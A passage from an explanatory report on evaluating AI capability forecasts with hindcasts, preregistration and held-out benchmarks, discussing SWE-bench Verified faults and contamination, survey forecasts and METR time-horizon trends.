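Private tests might also change what developers work on. No one can rerun the real AI market to check, so Dave and colleagues used their simulated market to compare fully public benchmarks with fully private ones. When language models made the developers' decisions, keeping the benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When simple rules made the decisions instead, the gap narrowed on 9 of 13.

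The widening occurs in the simulation because a private benchmark, besides hiding its questions, rewards a somewhat different mix of abilities from the public version. The clinical benchmark mostly rewards knowledge, but its private version gives more credit for reasoning. The simulated developers had already improved reasoning because other benchmarks rewarded it, so scores rose while customers were no happier. When the researchers kept the mix the same and changed only how scores were reported, this consistent pattern disappeared.

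The result depends on the researchers' assumptions. In the rule-based runs, the clinical and legal gaps never widened when the runs started with a different set of benchmarks. The result is only a hypothesis about real private tests, but testers could examine it by checking whether their hidden questions require the same abilities as their public ones.

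## What checking a forecast against later models can show

A held-out test can measure how much tuning raised an existing model's benchmark score. To check a forecasting method, researchers have to compare its predictions with later models' scores. They can publish a forecast and wait, or run a hindcast, which forecasts from a past date using only the data available then.

### How to run a hindcast

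1. Choose the past date and define the target exactly, including the benchmark's version, the questions that count and the software around the model.
2. Collect the scores that people could have seen on that date, with the values they had then.
3. Fix the method before looking at any later score. This covers which models to include, which curve to fit and how to calculate the interval.
4. Predict every later model that meets the definition, including those with awkward results.
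5. Make the same predictions with two simple baselines. One assumes that the best score will not change, and the other that it will rise by as much as it did in the previous period.
6. Report the errors of the method and both baselines, and the share of results that fell inside the method's intervals.
7. Move the date forward and repeat.

Comparing a forecast with simple baselines matters because a small error can be easy to achieve. Suppose the best score was 50% last year, is 60% now and turns out to be 69% next year. A method that predicted 72% would miss by only 3 points, but assuming another 10-point gain would give 70% and miss by 1.

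Interval coverage shows whether the forecaster was too confident or not confident enough. If the method gives 80% intervals, about 80% of the results should fall inside them. The evaluation should also report how wide the intervals are, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the result.

### How later information gets in

A hindcast looks better than it should if it uses information from after the chosen date. A measure of general ability such as PC-1 can introduce such information if a researcher calculates its weights from all models, because the weights then reflect how later models' scores differ. Pimpale and colleagues avoided this by refitting PC-1 at each step on the models available by then.

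The choice of benchmarks can also leak information. A hindcast run in 2026 needs benchmarks with scores from both 2024 and 2026, so it omits those that models saturated within months or that developers abandoned. Nobody in 2024 knew which ones would last. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar bias in forecasting questions written afterwards from news reports. For example, someone in 2024 could have asked what a company's revenue would be in late 2025. If the company shut down early in 2025, the answer is zero, but few news reports would lead anyone to write that question.

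Old scores can also change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered one GPT-4 version's from 8.5 to 3.6, mainly because METR changed its tasks. A hindcast set in late 2025 should use the old figures. Finance has the same problem. Paleka and colleagues mention that Enron restated several years of earnings in 2002 and that many databases no longer contain the original numbers.

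A hindcast is too easy when closely related models fall on both sides of the cutoff date. A lightly retrained model's scores are easy to predict from those of the version released a month earlier. A real forecaster could also have used the earlier version, so including it is legitimate, but success with such pairs is weak evidence that the method can predict the next generation. It helps to report errors separately for models with a close relative in the earlier data.

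A language model used as the forecaster may reproduce outcomes from its training data instead of predicting them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether an instruction can prevent this. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments, with and without an instruction to use only what was known before January 2023. Some questions were settled before any model's training data ended, and the rest after every model's training data ended. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the questions settled earlier. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage.

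Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, so the older questions were not much easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, which only one model's training data covered. That model had a Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) of 0.136, and the other had 0.204. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the leak, because almost none of it mentioned later events.

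Paleka and colleagues describe leaks that affect even a model with no memory of the outcome. Date limits on web searches are unreliable, and a search engine may rank old pages by what became important later. The question can also reveal the answer. If a researcher running a hindcast in 2026 asks whether any model will reach 90% by 2030, they can already score it only if the answer is yes. A language model's hindcast of benchmark scores is therefore safest when the scores appeared after that model's release.

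### Public or clean scores on either side

A hindcast without leaks can still test the wrong thing. The scores used to make the forecast and the scores used to check it can each be either public or clean (taken from held-out items).

| Predicted from | Outcome | What repeated success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Public scores | Public scores | The method can forecast public scores while developers' tuning continues as before |
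| Public scores | Clean scores | Public scores, perhaps after a correction, can predict results on unseen questions of the same kind |
| Clean scores | Clean scores | Results on unseen questions follow a trend that a forecaster can extend |
| Clean scores | Public scores | Tuning adds little to public scores, or a predictable amount |

Most published hindcasts, including those by Pimpale and colleagues and those on Epoch AI's common scale, use earlier public scores to predict later public scores. They help someone who wants to predict the next leaderboard result. But as the three-year example showed, they can't distinguish growth in ability from growth in the score gain that comes from tuning.

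If clean scores predict a public score of 60% and the actual score is 68%, the tuning gain has probably grown, or the public questions are easier. Testing older models on both sets of questions helps to tell which. If a forecast based on public scores is higher than the actual clean score, developers may have tuned more than before, or ability may have grown more slowly.

### The SWE-bench Verified forecast

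In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a best score of 80.9% at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the same score for late February, so the forecast was about 6 points too high.

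The forecast looks better at a slightly later date. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. On 7 April, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released. *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* reports that the model scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The best score had risen by only 6 points in the six months to February, so extending that pace would have predicted about 82% in early April, much further from the actual score than the year-old forecast was.

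This comparison depends on one model, and R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that Anthropic ran the tests itself and that nobody had independently verified the figures. The comparison still shows why a forecaster should choose the scoring dates in advance. Record scores rise in jumps, so the same forecast can be too high one month and too low the next.

The other forecast for January 2026, 54% with a simple agent, can't be checked against these scores because developers use their own software and settings. Pimpale and colleagues limited their agent to 50 messages and 2 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Checking the forecast would require running the same agent with the newer models.

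Even the 87% forecast is hard to interpret because some of the benchmark's problems are faulty. In its analysis, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the audited problems. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name would fail.

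OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the problems in training. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced one fix when given only the task's identifier. Having seen the fix is especially useful when the tests check for something the description leaves out. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible, and that its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter it had learned about from Django's release notes.

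Faulty tests lower scores, and exposure to the problems in training raises them. The 59.4% of audited problems found to be faulty amount to 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the forecast of 87% would have been impossible to reach. But a model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30 of the 500 problems, so it must have solved at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. The published scores don't show whether it remembered details from training, guessed the unstated requirements, or was less hindered by some faults than the reviewers expected.

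The forecast's 6-point error therefore applies only to the public score. Models' real ability to fix bugs in early 2026 could have been higher or lower than Pimpale and colleagues' trend implied.

### Other forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict benchmark results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast results on three of the same benchmarks for January 2026, so one table can show both sets of forecasts. The starting scores include those OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024.

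| Benchmark | Starting score | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both sets of forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the survey median missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. Most of the survey's advantage comes from Cybench and OSWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, a forecast of no change would have missed by 9 points, hardly worse than the survey's 7.

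The opposite errors help to locate the fault in Pimpale and colleagues' method. They used the same forecast of Elo ratings for every benchmark, so an Elo forecast that was too low would have made all the scores too low. At least one of the errors must come from the step between Elo and the benchmark score. They had noted that teams had put far less effort into getting high scores on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified. More effort in 2025 would have raised Cybench scores faster than the old relationship implied, though models may also have become unusually good at cybersecurity. (The RE-Bench comparison is rougher, because the forecast assumed little effort to get the best out of a model and the result covers only five of the seven tasks.)

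Some of the people surveyed expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because many laboratories optimise for it. Many thought that laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, since these might suggest that a model is dangerous. A forecaster of public scores therefore has to predict what developers will do with a benchmark as well as how capable their models will be.

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the result before o3's announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so the overall figure of 40% seems to combine two opposite errors. Also, the starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test, but the result came from a test run by Epoch, which usually gets somewhat lower scores.

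Participants could add an 80% interval to each forecast. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the result, which is close to the intended 80%. But everyone who forecast a given benchmark was predicting the same number, so the nearly 700 intervals amount to only five tests. The same people were worse at predicting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Only 58% of those intervals contained the result, and the median forecast was $16 billion, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

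### Two forecasts that were far too low

Late in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

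The 14% forecast of the public score was clearly wrong, but the result is weak evidence about ability. A reader noted in a comment under the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, so the experts were in effect predicting that the best model would solve two. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true accuracy of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one model gets such a lucky result is higher when several compete for the record.

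A longer series of measurements gives a similar picture for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Extending the trend for a little over 11 months, to the release of Claude Opus 4.6, gives

60 × 2^(11.4/7) ≈ 185 minutes, or 3.1 hours

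The measured value was 11 hours and 59 minutes, almost four times as long, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

In the meantime, METR had expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and switched testing software. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons by up to a quarter. The new tasks made progress look faster, with a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, compared with 165 on the old suite.

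The trend can be checked on the old suite alone using Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from the old estimate of 56 minutes, the trend gives 137 minutes, but METR measured 289. So the trend was already too low before the tasks changed. However, the 95% interval for that measurement, 110 to 1,268 minutes, included the forecast. On the new suite, the forecast of 146 minutes fell just below the interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

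The 12-hour estimate is also uncertain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger suite as nearly saturated, and with so few tasks that Opus 4.6 cannot do, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Other reasonable curves lower the time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR's lowest estimate for Opus 4.6, which leaves out public tasks and adjusts for errors in the estimated task lengths, is 5 hours and 9 minutes. That is still well above 3.1 hours, so the trend probably underestimated progress, though perhaps by less than a factor of four.

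*METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on compute. If that is right, a forecaster who switches to the faster trend could soon overestimate growth instead of underestimating it.

These cases do not support a fixed correction for tuning. Lowering every forecast to allow for tuning would have improved accuracy on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 and reduced it on Cybench, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon. Tuning makes a forecast of ability too high if other things stay the same, but in 2025 ability, tuning and test conditions all changed together.

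### What publishing a forecast first adds

A preregistered forecast avoids most of the leaks in a hindcast because the outcome does not exist when the forecaster commits to a method. It also stops a researcher from trying twenty methods on old data and reporting the one that happened to fit best.

The forecast has to be exact, however. Pimpale and colleagues predict 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified in their abstract, but 55% and 85% in their list of contributions. The difference is small, but a preregistration should give one number for each prediction. It should also name the set of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5's score covered 477 of the 500 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's covered 489, and Epoch itself uses 484. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks could score from 72% to 76% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solves.

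Preregistration does not make a public score clean, so a correct forecast of one is still evidence only about public scores.

Building a track record also takes a long time because developers release few frontier models. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for ten releases whose outcomes are independent. If the intervals are accurate, six or fewer results will fall inside them 12% of the time. If the intervals really cover only 60% of outcomes, eight or more results will fall inside them 17% of the time. Ten releases therefore can't reliably distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one.

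Predicting many benchmarks for one model adds less information than it seems to. If the errors of n forecasts all have correlation ρ with each other, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8. A forecaster can even exploit the correlation. Paleka and colleagues describe someone who picks the winner of a 50/50 election and makes every other political prediction fit that guess, which gives an excellent record half the time. A forecaster who stakes every benchmark prediction on one breakthrough next year could look just as good by luck.

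Even a long record of successful forecasts is a guide only while developers treat the benchmark as they did before. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark for faults too. It is unknown how much of the rise came from tuning, but success at predicting the last few points on SWE-bench Verified would have been little help in predicting scores on a new benchmark that developers had just begun to report widely.

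### Forecasts scored on both public and fresh questions

A better test of whether public scores predict ability would combine preregistration with held-out questions. Before the next models come out, forecasters would publish predictions of each model's score on a public benchmark, on a fresh set of comparable questions, and on tasks that require the same skill in a different format. Testers would then run the new models and several older ones on all three. The older models' scores would show whether the fresh questions were harder than the public ones.

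If the forecasts are right for public questions but too high for fresh ones, the gain from leaked answers or selection has probably grown. If they are right for both but too high for tasks in a different format, practice with the benchmark's format is a likely reason. If they are right for all three over several releases from different companies, that would be good evidence that the trend in public scores had followed ability over that period.

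One release would reveal only large differences, because the gap between scores on two sets of 500 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points. The testers would also need new questions for each round.

METR's results for Opus 4.6 come close to part of this design. The seven-month trend was public almost a year before the model's release, and 194 of the 228 tasks are private. Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 12 hours on all tasks and 7 hours and 11 minutes on the private tasks alone. For most other models, the two figures differ by only 5% to 10%. The trend predicted 3.1 hours, which is too low in both cases, so the public tasks can't explain the whole error.

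Almost all of the difference of nearly five hours comes from RE-Bench, which supplies five of the public tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. The difference could be a sign of tuning, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 is also strong at other tasks where the aim is to make a program or model perform as well as possible. METR suspects that the gap mainly reflects how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

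These results are not the full test because nobody made a separate forecast for the private tasks in advance. The private tasks also resemble the public ones, so they would not reveal a gain from practice on that kind of work. MCP-Atlas and GIM already have public and private parts, so forecasters could start by publishing predictions for both before the next models come out.
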